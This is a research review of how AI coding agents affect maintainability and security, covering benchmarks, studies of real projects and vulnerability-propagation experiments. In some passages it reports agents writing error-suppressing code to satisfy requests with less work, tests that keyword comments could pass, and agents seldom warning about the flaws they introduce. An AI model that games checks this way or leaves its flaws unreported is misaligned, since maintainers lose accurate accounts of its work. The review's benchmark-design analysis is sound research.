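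As agents worked through a project, recall kept growing almost linearly while precision levelled off. Deng and colleagues conclude that agents can still add features late in a project but cannot stop damage to existing ones from accumulating. They also found that a growing share of Claude Opus 4.6's failures came from earlier, unrepaired faults. Tests can detect these behavioural faults. The fall from 80% to 38% does not show how much harder the agents' code would have been to extend with the bugs fixed.

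### Separating bugs from bad structure

Cuadron and Gupta designed BOBA-Bench to answer that question. It contains 280 chains of 20 requests from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request starts a new conversation, and the agent works on the code as it stood after the previous request. The researchers tested ten recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

They report that agents complete 95% of requests given one at a time but only 51% of chains. The gap is smaller than it looks, because an agent with a 95% chance of completing each of 20 independent requests would complete all 20 only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). On a stricter measure, which requires every request to pass immediately and nothing to ever break, agents completed 39% of chains. Cuadron and Gupta found that a steady failure rate of 3% to 6% per request reproduces this result.

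Experiments that vary the existing code an agent must extend are more informative. In one, an agent attempts the same request on code written by the project's developers and on its own code, which it produced by retrying each earlier request until the result passed the hidden tests. Another measures how often agents succeed when they have failed earlier requests and no one has told them.

| Next request succeeds | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5 |
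|---|---|---|---|
| On human code | 96.5% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| On the agent's own verified code | 95.9% | 91.2% | 92.8% |
| After no failed requests | 96.5% | 95.8% | 93.3% |
| After one failed request | 93.6% | 92.2% | 88.2% |
| After two | 91.9% | 86.0% | 84.4% |
| After three or more | 78.1% | 61.1% | 81.0% |

For every model tested, agents' failure rates on human code and on verified agent code differed by at most 4 points. Undetected mistakes had a larger effect. A chain with three failures probably also contains harder requests, so Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same requests on the developers' code for comparison. Agents failed 9 to 19 points more often on the broken code.

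Cuadron and Gupta conclude that worse code does not cause the decline. That conclusion is too strong for some models. If Claude Opus 5's gap of 3.6 points is real and applies to every request, its chance of 20 successes in a row falls from 34% on human code to 16% on its own code. Patel and colleagues also found that three of four older models did worse on agents' code that had passed its tests. The agents in BOBA-Bench were extending projects that people had designed, so the results may not apply to programs that agents have built from nothing. Success rates also do not include the extra tokens or edits that poor structure might require.

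Testing after each request is therefore important. Agents completed 59% of chains, up from 51%, when they were told only that verification had failed and were allowed one repair. They could not reliably do this check themselves. When asked whether a finished implementation was correct, they were right 53% of the time.

### Newer models

Newer models complete more of the chains in BOBA-Bench. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 39.2%, Opus 5 completed 61.6% and Opus 5.5 completed 66.7%. GPT-5.6-sol completed 45.2% and GPT-6 Astra completed 53.2%. The share of chains in which a previously passing test failed at some point fell from 42.4% for Opus 4.8 to 22.9% for Opus 5.5.

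Structure has not improved as consistently. In Orlanski and colleagues' results, average erosion in OpenAI's models fell from 0.73 for GPT 5.2 Codex to 0.49 for GPT 5.5, but in Anthropic's it rose from 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.7, the newest models in those results, are no longer the leading ones. Kadam has since tested thirteen current models on benchmarks that include SlopCodeBench, and concludes that maintainability rises with a model's general capability.

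## Code quality in real projects after AI tools are adopted

Agents in these benchmarks mostly work alone. In a real project, people decide which tasks to give an agent, review its code and can stop using the agent, so the effect on quality depends on their choices as well as on the model. Researchers can rarely assign AI tools to real projects at random, so they need another way to estimate what would have happened without the tools.

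### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied open-source projects that had started using Cursor. Cursor reads optional configuration files that control how its agent behaves, and developers often save these files with the project's code. The researchers dated adoption from the first commit that touched such a file. They found the files in 3,306 GitHub projects and kept 806 that had at least 10 stars, a filter that removes most toy and classroom projects. The median project had three contributors and 209 commits.

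The comparison group was 1,380 projects that did not adopt Cursor during the study, chosen by propensity score matching. This method estimates how likely each project was to adopt Cursor in a given month and pairs adopters with non-adopters that were about equally likely to do so. The estimate used each project's age and its activity in each of the previous six months.

The researchers then used difference-in-differences, a method that subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among adopters:

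effect = (ln *Y*after − ln *Y*before) for adopters − (ln *Y*after − ln *Y*before) for the comparison group.

Suppose complexity rises by 60% in projects that adopt Cursor and by 20% in similar projects over the same months. The effect is ln 1.6 − ln 1.2 ≈ 0.29, or a 33% increase (1.6/1.2 ≈ 1.33). The subtraction removes anything constant about a project, such as its programming language, and anything that affected all projects equally, such as a general decline in open-source activity. The study used a refined version of this method, which fits a model to the months without Cursor and uses it to predict each adopter's later complexity if it had not adopted Cursor.

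The method assumes that adopters and comparison projects would have followed parallel trends if nobody had adopted Cursor. The two groups did not differ significantly in the months before adoption, which supports the assumption but can't prove it. A team might adopt Cursor because it is about to start a large new feature. Its activity would look normal until then, and the study would attribute the burst of new code to the tool.

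| Outcome | Average change after adoption | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +2.6% | 4.4 |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% | 13.7 |
| Static analysis warnings | +30.3% | 6.7 |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | 4.8 |
| Cognitive complexity | +41.6% | 7.6 |

The changes in commits and duplication are not statistically significant. The increase in lines added came almost entirely at the start. Projects added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but the gain was gone after two months. Warnings and complexity stayed high. (The paper's discussion gives the rise in complexity as 25%, which conflicts with its own results.)

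This contrast partly reflects how the researchers measured each outcome. Lines added is a monthly flow, while warnings and complexity are totals for the whole program, so a two-month burst of new code raises them for as long as the code remains, even if nobody uses Cursor again. The only quality measure expressed as a proportion, the share of duplicated lines, did not rise significantly.

In a second analysis, which accounted for how fast each codebase was growing, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, but complexity was still 9% higher than in comparable projects. He and colleagues conclude that Cursor may not cause more warnings than any other way of producing the same amount of code, but that it does make code more complex.

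The 9% estimates the effect within a single month, because the second analysis holds the previous month's complexity constant. Monthly effects can accumulate. If half of each month's deviation carried over to the next, a 9% increase repeated every month would build up to about 19%. The 9% is therefore not the part of the 41.6% that code growth fails to explain, and the main analysis also lists lines of code among its controls. Both estimates rely on cognitive complexity, which is only a partial guide to how well people understand code.

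Some of the comparison projects probably used AI too, because pasting code from a chatbot leaves no configuration file. The study therefore measures the effect of adding Cursor to whatever tools people already had. Quality effects were stronger in projects where the people who edited Cursor's configuration also made at least 80% of the commits, as one would expect if Cursor caused those effects. The data end in August 2025, so they do not cover newer models.

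### Does the extra complexity slow projects down?

He and colleagues describe a self-reinforcing cycle in which a burst of new code leaves behind technical debt that slows later work. They estimated how strongly each month's complexity and warnings affect the number of lines added in the next month. With complexity, the relevant part of the model is

ln(lines added next month) = 1.044 × Cursor − 0.718 × ln(complexity) + other terms,

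where Cursor is 1 after adoption and 0 before. Adoption alone multiplies the lines added by e^1.044 ≈ 2.84. For higher complexity to cancel this gain, it would have to grow by a factor *r* such that 0.718 × ln *r* = 1.044, which gives *r* ≈ 4.3. That is an increase of about three times the original amount. The same calculation for warnings, with a coefficient of −0.588, requires an increase of about five times the original amount.

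The average increases were far smaller. A 41.6% rise in complexity would reduce the next month's added lines by about 22% (1.416^−0.718 ≈ 0.78), and a 30.3% rise in warnings would reduce them by about 14%. Neither reduction comes close to cancelling a near-tripling. The paper also reports that doubling complexity cuts the lines added by 64.5%, but its published coefficient implies about 39%. The feedback may be real, but it explains only a small part of why the gain disappeared.

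The researchers accept that debt alone probably doesn't explain it, and suggest that many developers tried Cursor with enthusiasm, became frustrated and stopped using it. Projects still added more lines in months when somebody edited the Cursor configuration. This fits their explanation, but people also edit configuration files more in months when they are working on the project anyway. Adding fewer lines is not necessarily a sign of trouble, since a team that spends a month simplifying its code may add very few.

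### GitClear's figures for 2023 to 2026

LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports a June 2026 analysis that GitClear, a company that sells code analytics, made with GitKraken. The analysis covered 623 million code changes, and about a quarter of the commits were AI-assisted.

| Measure | Change from the earlier baseline |
|---|---|
| Duplicated blocks of five or more lines | +81% |
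| Moved code, a sign of refactoring | −70% |
| Updates to code untouched for over a year | −74% |
| Calls to other functions in new commits | −35% |
| Constructs that hide errors | +47% |

The last row includes code that catches an error and carries on without dealing with its cause. Bill Harding, GitClear's chief executive, explains that an agent can satisfy a request with less work by writing code that never raises an error than by working out which inputs to expect. Maintainers later have to find out which error handling serves a purpose. Patel and colleagues also found that silent changes to error handling were associated with agents' failures on the next task.

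A trend over several years does not isolate the effect of AI, because hiring, the mix of projects and GitClear's customers may also have changed. The figures suggest that something else contributed. If AI-assisted commits contained a quarter of all changed lines and never moved any code, while other commits behaved as before, moved code would fall by 25%. AI-assisted commits could produce a fall of 70% on their own only if they contained at least 70% of the changed lines. Larger-than-average AI-assisted commits and unlabelled AI-written code in other commits may explain the difference. If they don't, people writing code without AI must also be refactoring less.

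GitClear's *Canonical List of Data-Backed AI Developer Productivity and Code Quality Research* summarises a January 2026 study in which heavy AI users produced 4 to 10 times as much lasting code as non-users, and about nine times as much churn (code that somebody soon rewrites). It attributes the difference in output to which developers use AI most. The extra churn could be a by-product of higher output. At ten times the output, heavy users would have slightly less churn per lasting line than non-users, but at four times the output they would have more than double.

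Kadam classes GitClear's work as grey literature with weaker methodological guarantees than academic studies, and does not use it as evidence for or against any technique. GitClear also has a commercial interest, since worries about code quality help sell tools that measure it. But Harding also told LeadDev that he found it encouraging that duplication had not increased as much as before.

### Surveys of delivery stability

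DORA, a research programme at Google, surveys software teams about their work. Its measures include throughput (how quickly changes reach users) and stability (how rarely those changes fail and need repair). ITWeb reports that in DORA's 2024 results, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% decrease in throughput and a 7.2% decrease in stability.

In 2025, AI adoption became positively associated with throughput, but it was still negatively associated with stability, according to Google Cloud (2025). Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, likewise says that throughput improves but stability often gets worse. LeadDev reports that DORA's 2026 analysis of the return on investment in AI also pointed to instability.

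*DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) draws on survey responses from nearly 5,000 technology professionals and more than 100 hours of qualitative data. It describes AI as an amplifier of an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses, and architecture seems to be one of them. Google Cloud reports that teams with loosely coupled systems and fast feedback saw gains, while teams with tightly coupled systems and slow processes saw little or no benefit. This is what one would expect from Parnas's argument for information hiding.

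These are associations between people's survey answers. A company under pressure to release quickly may both adopt AI and have more failures, so the survey could show a link even if AI had no effect. Stability measures failures after release, and better behavioural tests would catch many of those, so a drop in stability doesn't show that code has become harder to change.

### Issues traced to individual commits

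Project-wide figures mix the work of people and AI. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) instead examined 302,579 commits with one of five AI assistants recorded as author or co-author. The commits came from 6,299 GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. The researchers ran static analysis on the code just before and after each commit. They attributed an issue to the commit if the issue was new and on a line the commit had changed.

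The analysis tools detected 484,366 issues, of which 89.3% were code smells, 6.0% were correctness issues and 4.7% were security issues. All of them came from 9.1% of the commits. These 27,677 commits introduced about 17.5 issues each on average.

The most common code smell was an error handler that catches too many kinds of error. In ArchiveBox, a tool for saving web pages, Claude Code wrote a function that loads a data file and silently ignores any error, so the program treats a damaged file as empty. The project fixed this within hours. In Firecrawl, a web-scraping tool, Devin passed a variable called `cache` that did not exist. The fault remained for 42 days, although any test that ran that line would have exposed it.

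Commits by AI assistants removed 439,817 code smells and introduced 432,748, a net reduction of 7,069, but they introduced more correctness and security issues than they removed. The removal counts include issues that vanished because a commit replaced the surrounding code, so not all 439,817 removals were deliberate repairs.

Liu and colleagues searched for each issue in the latest version of its project and found 22.7% still there. Age made little difference, with 21.3% of issues less than three months old remaining, compared with 22.8% of those more than nine months old. This suggests that developers remove most issues early or not at all, although the older issues came from earlier models and different projects.

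The number of surviving issues passed 100,000 by February 2026, but it would have grown even if AI-written code had been improving, because the number of AI commits was rising so fast. The study has no human comparison group, so the 22.7% survival rate could be better or worse than that of human-written code. The researchers deliberately left out such a group because a commit with no trace of AI may still contain AI-written code, which could bias the comparison. When they checked a sample of issues by hand, about 14% were false alarms.

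### Comparisons with human code from the same projects

For *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) identified AI code through comments such as "generated by ChatGPT". They matched each piece with human code of similar length from the same project, in the same language and from a nearby directory where possible. To avoid mistaking unmarked AI code for human code, they took the human code from before each project's first known AI-involved commit. They matched 36,855 functions and other small units, and 7,471 whole files.

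The two kinds of code had very similar structure. Many of the 77 metrics showed statistically significant differences, but most of these differences were small, and with so much data even tiny ones are significant. AI code had more comments and triggered fewer warnings from the analysis tool CodeQL (10.0 per thousand lines, versus 13.6), though high-risk warnings were equally common in both. Warnings about error handling made up a larger share of the AI code's total, which fits the findings of GitClear and of Liu and colleagues.

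In Mao and colleagues' data, 27.6% of lines in human files were duplicates, compared with 14.3% in AI files, which contradicts GitClear's trend. Part of the gap may come from the method. The researchers worried that having up to two human controls per AI sample would inflate the human figure, which suggests that they looked for copies only among the sampled files. If so, they would have missed a function that an AI file copied from an unsampled file in its project. When they kept only one control per sample, human code still had more copies across files.

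In the first seven days after a commit, AI-involved code differed little from other code, but after 30 and 90 days it had received more edits from more people and had taken longer to stabilize. A small group of repeatedly edited commits accounted for most of the difference.

The choice of controls could produce the same pattern. The human code came from periods when a project had matured and its size was nearly constant, so that AI code would not be compared with immature early work. But code written in a quiet period will usually be edited less over the next 90 days, whoever wrote it, and the AI code came from later periods that might have been much busier.

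In *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared files that coding agents and people created in the same project during the same period. They sampled 508 files from each group across 100 popular projects and followed them for at least six months.

| Later commits | Agent-written files | Human-written files |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,543 | 1,695 |
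| Bug fixes | 181 | 284 |
| New features | 336 | 256 |
| Refactoring | 219 | 256 |
| Documentation | 166 | 275 |
| Made by AI agents | 16.8% | 7.0% |

In the first month, agents' files received about half as many commits as human files, but the gap narrowed from the fourth month on, and the overall difference was only 9%. The difference in bug fixes was larger, at 36%, though the commit categories are approximate because an automatic classifier with about 78% precision assigned them. People made 83% of the later changes to the agents' files, so human developers did most of the maintenance work.

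*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) offers similar evidence on a much larger scale. In its census of 180 million repositories, developers reversed commits by Claude Code 32% less often than human commits. For each human bug fix, the paper also looked at the previous commit to the same file. If AI commits caused bugs in proportion to their number, their share of these previous commits should match their share of all commits in the project. Claude Code's share of the previous commits was only 0.33 times its share of all commits.

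That ratio can fall below 1 even if AI and human code are equally buggy. People tend to return to files they already work on, so the commit before a human's fix is likely to be another human's. Timing could have the same effect if the fixes come from a project's entire history. Suppose a project has 100 human commits, followed by 100 more of which half are by an agent whose code is as buggy as the humans'. The agent's overall share is 25%. People make 20 bug fixes in the first period and 10 in the second, and the agent wrote the preceding commit for half of the later ones. Its share of preceding commits is then 5/30, or 17%, which gives a ratio of 0.67.

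### What few later changes can mean

A file may need few later changes because it works well, but Sawada and colleagues warn against treating few changes as a sign of quality. Developers may avoid changing code they find hard to understand, or the program may hardly use the file.

The number of changes made to a file is the number people want multiplied by the share they carry out. Suppose that over six months, people want four changes to one file and make all four. They want 20 changes to another file, but its code is so confusing that they make only four, and either give up on the rest or write a new function elsewhere. Both files show four commits, but the second has a high change cost (*K* in the earlier notation), which has kept its count low.

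Files written by agents received more new features than files written by humans, so developers don't seem to have been afraid to change the agents' files. Sawada and colleagues suggest that the features were added because the agents had left requirements incomplete. Few bug fixes could mean few bugs or few users to report them. The study also did not match files by purpose or importance.

Records of which requests people abandoned or worked around, and of how long each change took, would help to distinguish these explanations. The randomised experiment in *Echoes of AI* avoided the problem by giving every developer who took over the code the same change to make.

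### How well each design supports a causal claim

*Echoes of AI* used random assignment, which gives the strongest evidence that AI caused a difference, but it covered one small application. The table ranks the studies of real projects from strongest to weakest.

| Source | Compared with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | The same projects before adoption, and similar projects in the same months | Teams may adopt the tool when they start a burst of new work |
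| Sawada and colleagues | Human files from the same project and period | Files may differ in purpose and importance |
| Mao and colleagues | Earlier human code of similar length in the same project | Human code comes from quieter periods |
| *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* | Human commits, and each project's overall share of AI commits | People and agents may work on different files and tasks |
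| DORA | Teams that report using less AI | Teams differ in many other ways, and the data are self-reported |
| GitClear | Earlier years | Everything else that changed over those years |
| Liu and colleagues | No human comparison | Cannot show whether people would have done better |

The Cursor study ranks first because it is the only one in the table that compares each project's change over time with that of similar projects. The order of the next two studies depends on the outcome being measured. Observing both kinds of file over the same months matters most for counting later edits, but matching code by length matters more for comparing structure, so Mao and colleagues have the better design for that purpose. Liu and colleagues have the most precise evidence of which commit introduced each problem, but they rank last because showing that AI makes code worse also requires an estimate of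 what people would have written without it.

The Cursor study has the strongest design but some of the oldest data. Most of its projects adopted the tool between August 2024 and March 2025, when Cursor's agent was new, while GitClear's much weaker comparison extends into 2026.

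## Security of code that passes its functional tests

Few of the issues that Liu and colleagues traced to AI assistants' commits concerned security. But an analysis tool flags code that looks dangerous without establishing whether an attacker could exploit it. Benchmark designers can test this more directly by running the finished program and attacking it.

### Scoring function and security together

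Suppose the online shop wants to let customers download their invoices. An agent writes a feature that takes a file name and returns that file. The feature passes functional tests that request three invoices, check that each one arrives intact, and check that a misspelt name produces an error. But the code doesn't limit which files the feature may read, so it would also return the shop's list of passwords if a customer entered that file's name.

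A security test can request a file outside the invoice folder and fail if the feature returns the file's contents. This test is not enough by itself, because a feature that refuses every request would also pass.

| Version of the download feature | Functional tests | Security test |
|---|---|---|
| Returns any file on the server | pass | fail |
| Refuses every request | fail | pass |
| Returns invoices and refuses other files | pass | pass |

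A joint benchmark runs both kinds of test and gives credit only for the last row. Let *F*ₜ be 1 if the program for task *t* passes all its functional tests and 0 otherwise, and let *S*ₜ be the same for its security tests. The joint score over *n* tasks is

joint score = Σ *F*ₜ*S*ₜ / *n*.

A program that does nothing can get a high security score if the score ignores whether the program works. Kadam cites a re-evaluation in which 37% to 60% of the outputs classed as secure did not work.

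Dividing the joint score by the share of programs that work gives the share of working programs that are secure. This figure is useful to someone who has accepted a program because it passed its tests, but it can mislead when used to compare agents. An agent that completes 10 of 100 tasks, nine of them securely, scores 90%. An agent that completes 90 tasks, 60 of them securely, scores only 67%, although it produces more than six times as many programs that are both working and secure.

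### Making a security test from a known vulnerability

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. Of the vulnerabilities, 115 came from public records, and five security experts based the other 35 on flaws in their companies' code. Each vulnerability comes with a vulnerable and a repaired version of the program, and the researchers used both to check their tests.

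| | Functional tests | Security tests |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable version | must pass | must fail |
| Repaired version | must pass | must pass |

The security tests must fail on the vulnerable version, or they would not detect the flaw, and pass on the repaired version, or they would require something other than the repair. The functional tests must pass on both versions, so that they neither detect the flaw nor reject a secure solution. SWE-bench selects its tests in a similar way.

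The public vulnerabilities came from the CVE-Factory dataset, whose existing tests the experts found unfit for grading. Many of the security tests searched the source files for a keyword or an error message from the repair, and some never loaded the program. An agent could pass some of them by adding a comment with the right words. The replacement tests attack the running program through the interface a real attacker would use, then check what happened. Of the 226 public vulnerabilities selected at this stage, 215 ended up with tests that gave all four required results.

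To catch any remaining tests that only searched the code's text, the researchers pasted every line of each repair into the vulnerable program as a comment. This didn't change the program's behavior, so the security tests were still required to fail. The researchers also looked at tests from earlier benchmarks. One test in SALLM, a Python benchmark, tries to make the program delete a protected file and checks for an expected error message, but doesn't check that the file still exists.

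The flaw in the invoice feature changes what the program does, so running the program is a more reliable check than inspecting its source code. Checking maintainability, by contrast, requires inspecting the source code, because running two programs that behave alike cannot distinguish them.

The researchers also had to prevent inactive programs from passing the security tests. They made the functional and security tests use the same route into the program, so an agent that disabled the route would fail the functional tests too. They also submitted an empty solution to each of 762 candidate tasks. It passed the security tests on eight, mostly because the program could not start without the missing code, so the attacks had nothing to reach. The researchers discarded the vulnerabilities in those eight tasks.

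Task descriptions can also reveal the repair, so one agent wrote them without access to it. A second agent with access rewrote any statement that hinted at the repair or required the vulnerable design, so that each description was true of both versions. The experts then checked every clause.

### Results for six models

Each vulnerability has three tasks, in which the agent fills in missing functions, rewrites whole files, or rebuilds a larger part of the project, usually up to 8,000 lines. The instructions describe only what the code should do.

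| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Share of working programs that are secure | Vulnerabilities avoided in all three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% | 8.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% | 2.0% |

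Kimi K3 ranks first on functional tests and last on the joint score. Even Claude Fable 5, which has the highest joint score, produced code that worked but had the vulnerability in 297 of 450 attempts (66%). It leads GPT-5.6 Sol by only two tasks, so their order means little. Several of the researchers work at Alibaba, whose model Qwen3.8-Max was used to help write the tests. Qwen3.8-Max was also one of the six models tested, but it finished in the middle.

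These percentages do not estimate how much AI-written code is vulnerable in general, because every task covers code that once contained a flaw, and the researchers favoured public vulnerabilities with large repairs in large projects. The results also don't show that agents write less secure code than people. The original programmers wrote the vulnerable version in every case, so their own joint score on these tasks would be close to zero.

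The type of flaw made a large difference. The next table combines all six models.

| Type of flaw | Vulnerabilities | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety (using memory outside the intended area) | 24 | 77.5% | 34.3% |
| File handling (reaching files that should be off limits) | 24 | 89.4% | 24.3% |
| Injection (treating a user's input as commands or code) | 40 | 86.4% | 23.9% |
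| Deserialization (rebuilding program objects from untrusted data) | 7 | 96.8% | 19.0% |
| Access control (allowing actions reserved for others) | 24 | 91.7% | 18.3% |
| Input validation (accepting harmful or oversized input) | 16 | 85.4% | 14.6% |
| Request forgery (making a server fetch what it should refuse) | 7 | 89.7% | 2.4% |
| Information exposure (revealing private data) | 8 | 88.2% | 0.7% |

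Wu and colleagues explain the order by where the defence comes from. A programmer who writes a careful loop will check its limits anyway, which also prevents many memory errors. But even a careful programmer cannot work out from the loop which data a customer may see, because the instructions never mention that policy.

One task closely resembles the invoice example. LocalAI, a program for running AI models, can load files from addresses that users supply. The repair checks that the file is inside the models folder, but all six models wrote code that would read any file on the server. GPT-5.6 Sol's version passed all 12 functional tests and failed all 11 security tests. The agent had tested its own work, but only with files from the permitted folder.

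In another task, Kimi K3 wrote a feature that imports settings from an archive. It tested the feature with 33 checks of its own and fixed a problem with corrupt archives, but none of the checks used a malicious archive. The feature passed all 14 functional tests and failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the flaw by using a restricted version of the file-reading tool that Kimi K3 used.

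It is debatable whether agents should have to infer unstated policies. The researchers' checks prove that a secure solution exists, but not that a security engineer given only the instructions would write one. It is reasonable to expect a program that reads files on request to limit which folders it can read. Guessing which fields of a customer record are private can be much harder, so the lowest scores may partly reflect missing information.

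The researchers reran four of the models with a one-sentence general reminder to write code that was secure as well as functional. GPT-5.6 Sol's joint score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, GLM-5.3's from 21.3% to 38.2% and Qwen3.8-Max's from 22.0% to 37.6%. How often their programs worked barely changed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score rose by only 1.1 points. So three of the models could avoid many of the flaws but did not by default. The reminder barely helped with request forgery and information exposure, as one would expect if agents lacked either the relevant policy or the habit of thinking about it.

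### BaxBench and SusVibes

Research on this problem goes back to 2021, when Pearce and colleagues found that about 40% of 1,689 programs generated by an early version of GitHub Copilot were vulnerable. They used static analysis and manual inspection but did not test whether the programs worked.

BaxBench, published in 2025, made it possible to score whole server programs on correctness and security together. Models write the programs from scratch, and the benchmark then runs attacks against them. Kadam reports that the attacks succeeded on around half of each model's correct programs. In Kadam's own tests in 2026, the leading closed models wrote programs that were both correct and secure 56.2% to 58.5% of the time. Among correct programs alone, the secure share must be at least as high, so attacks succeeded on at most 41.5% of the best model's correct programs. This is an improvement on the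 original results, but its size is unknown because 41.5% is only an upper limit.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark that tests agents on large existing projects. ("Vibe coding" means describing software to an agent and accepting the result with little review.) To create each task, the researchers found a change that had repaired a vulnerability in a Python project, went back to the version before the repair, and removed the whole vulnerable feature. The agent has to write the feature again from a description that does not mention security. The benchmark has 186 tasks, covering 79 types of weakness.

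The agent software SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet did best on functional tests. It produced working code for 57.0% of tasks and working, secure code for 11.8%, so 79% of its working solutions were vulnerable. SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro produced working code for only 37.1% of tasks, but working, secure code for slightly more, 12.9%.

One task asks for a function that checks passwords in Django. Claude's version gave correct answers but returned early in some cases, so an attacker could learn from the response time which usernames existed. Such a leak appears only when the timing of two runs is compared, which is awkward to test. Wu and colleagues found that one of SusVibes's public Django tests checks for a call to a protective function, which could penalise a different but equally safe design. Zhao and colleagues reviewed all their security tests by hand and rewrote those tied to one implementation.

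Stronger hints helped only a little in that study, where the basic instructions already included a general security reminder. Naming the exact type of weakness raised Claude's joint score from 11.8% to 15.1% but lowered its functional score by 1.6 points. When the agent had to identify likely weaknesses itself, the joint score rose to 14.5%, but the functional score fell by 7 points. The agent listed about seven types per task but often missed the right one.

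Kadam reran SusVibes in 2026 with current models. The leading models each produced working but vulnerable code on 38 to 44% of tasks. In the original study, Claude 4 Sonnet did so on 45%.

Security can improve even if the gap between the share of solutions that work and the share that are also secure stays the same. A model with shares of 90% and 50% has a gap of 40 points, as does one with 50% and 10%, but the first produces five times as many working, secure solutions. Kadam also found that models with better scores on ordinary programming tasks produced working, secure solutions much more often on SusVibes.

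Kadam notes that the gap is far larger than FrontierCode's quality penalty of 1 to 8 points. This comparison needs care because every SusVibes task contains a place where somebody once made a security mistake, while FrontierCode's tasks were not selected to contain comparable maintainability pitfalls.

### Existing vulnerabilities as templates

An agent working in an existing project reads the code around its task and may copy a flaw from it. Wu and colleagues suspected that this made small tasks harder to complete securely, because the code around a missing function suggests the original design. GPT-5.6 Sol's joint score did rise from 20.0% when it filled in functions to 30.7% when it rebuilt larger parts of a project. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score fell from 22.7% to 16.0% in the paper's own figures, although Wu and colleagues claim that no model's score fell.

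Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested the idea by keeping the task the same and changing the security of the code nearby. In one experiment, agents had to add a new server program to a folder in each of 96 tasks. The researchers ran the tasks with secure versions of other server programs in the folder, with vulnerable versions, and with none. The new program did not depend on the others.

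The joint score was 3.4 points lower on average with vulnerable neighbouring programs than with none, while secure neighbours raised it by 4.4 points. The effect appeared in all three models tested, although nobody had told the agents to look at the other programs. Neighbours made little consistent difference when their types of flaw could not occur in the new program, which suggests that agents were copying particular patterns and not just a general standard of work.

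The other experiment used 20 tasks from five real C and C++ projects. Agents filled in a missing section of code where a memory error had once occurred. Similar code elsewhere in the project either contained or lacked the necessary check.

All five models avoided the flaw less often when the similar code lacked the check. The drop ranged from 25 to 49 percentage points and averaged 35.4. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the flaw in 91% of attempts when the similar code was secure and in 42% when it was not. Nothing else about the task changed, which supports the conclusion that the missing check caused the drop.

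The 35-point average combines the harm from a bad example with the help from a good one. In some of the secure versions, the researchers had copied the repair into the similar code, which showed the agent what to write. The experiment had no neutral version, so it cannot separate the two effects. The researchers also selected tasks with closely similar code elsewhere in the project, which many real tasks lack.

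The C and C++ scores are not fully joint scores either. The researchers counted an attempt as successful if the project compiled and did not crash on one known input, so a function that did the wrong thing could still count as secure. This affects both versions of each task, so it is more likely to distort the scores than the difference between them.

Instructions changed how much agents copied existing code. When told to follow the project's style, they did 39 to 55 points worse with the insecure examples than with the secure ones. A warning about existing bugs or a general security reminder reduced the difference to between 11 and 32 points. In the server experiment, the warning also reduced the benefit of secure examples, so agents seemed to rely less on all existing code instead of rejecting only the insecure parts.

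Security can therefore conflict with maintainers' usual request that new code follow the project's conventions. Consistent code is easier to understand, and reviewers reject patches that ignore the conventions. But if a convention is unsafe, an agent that follows it adds another copy of the flaw, and the project then has to repair every copy. Sun and colleagues suggest that agents could gradually make whole projects less secure in this way. This is plausible, but they studied only single additions, not a series of additions to the same project.

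Three of the models were also asked to review their own vulnerable code for bugs, and they identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. When asked why they had written the code that way, they cited similar vulnerable code in 76.5% of cases. A model's explanation of its own output may not be accurate, so the controlled comparison is better evidence of copying. Unless asked, agents rarely mentioned the problem, and the share of vulnerable solutions that came with a warning ranged from 0% to 11.8%.

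### What tests and analysers leave out

A security test based on a known vulnerability checks only for that vulnerability. Suppose the shop repairs its invoice feature to refuse any file outside the invoice folder. The security test now passes, but a customer can still download somebody else's invoice, because all the invoices are in the same folder and nobody wrote a test for this. Sun and colleagues therefore treat the share of programs that pass as an upper limit on the share that are secure.

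*SecureVibeBench* (2025), which draws its tasks from 41 C and C++ projects, adds a static analyser to reduce this problem. Tests show whether the agent has recreated the original flaw, and the analyser searches for new ones. Analysers can also check code that no test runs. For example, an analyser can trace the requested file name through the invoice feature and warn that the name reaches a file-reading command without a check.

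The same warning may also appear when the check exists in a form that the tool does not recognise, and somebody then has to investigate a false alarm. Nor can the tool determine that invoice 40 belongs to customer 12 unless a programmer has specified how the shop assigns invoices. Code that ignores who owns an invoice has a design error, but it can look entirely normal. Kadam cites one re-evaluation in which static analysers overestimated how much code was secure by a factor of 7 to 21.

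### Memory-safe languages

Some remedies work even if nobody has anticipated the attack. A memory-safe language, such as Rust or Go, prevents a program from using memory outside the intended area by rejecting the code before it runs or stopping the program when it attempts such an access. Except in sections that programmers explicitly exempt, this protection covers every input, which testing cannot do. The C and C++ tasks in the copying experiment all involved memory errors, so in a memory-safe language most of those flaws would at worst have stopped the program.

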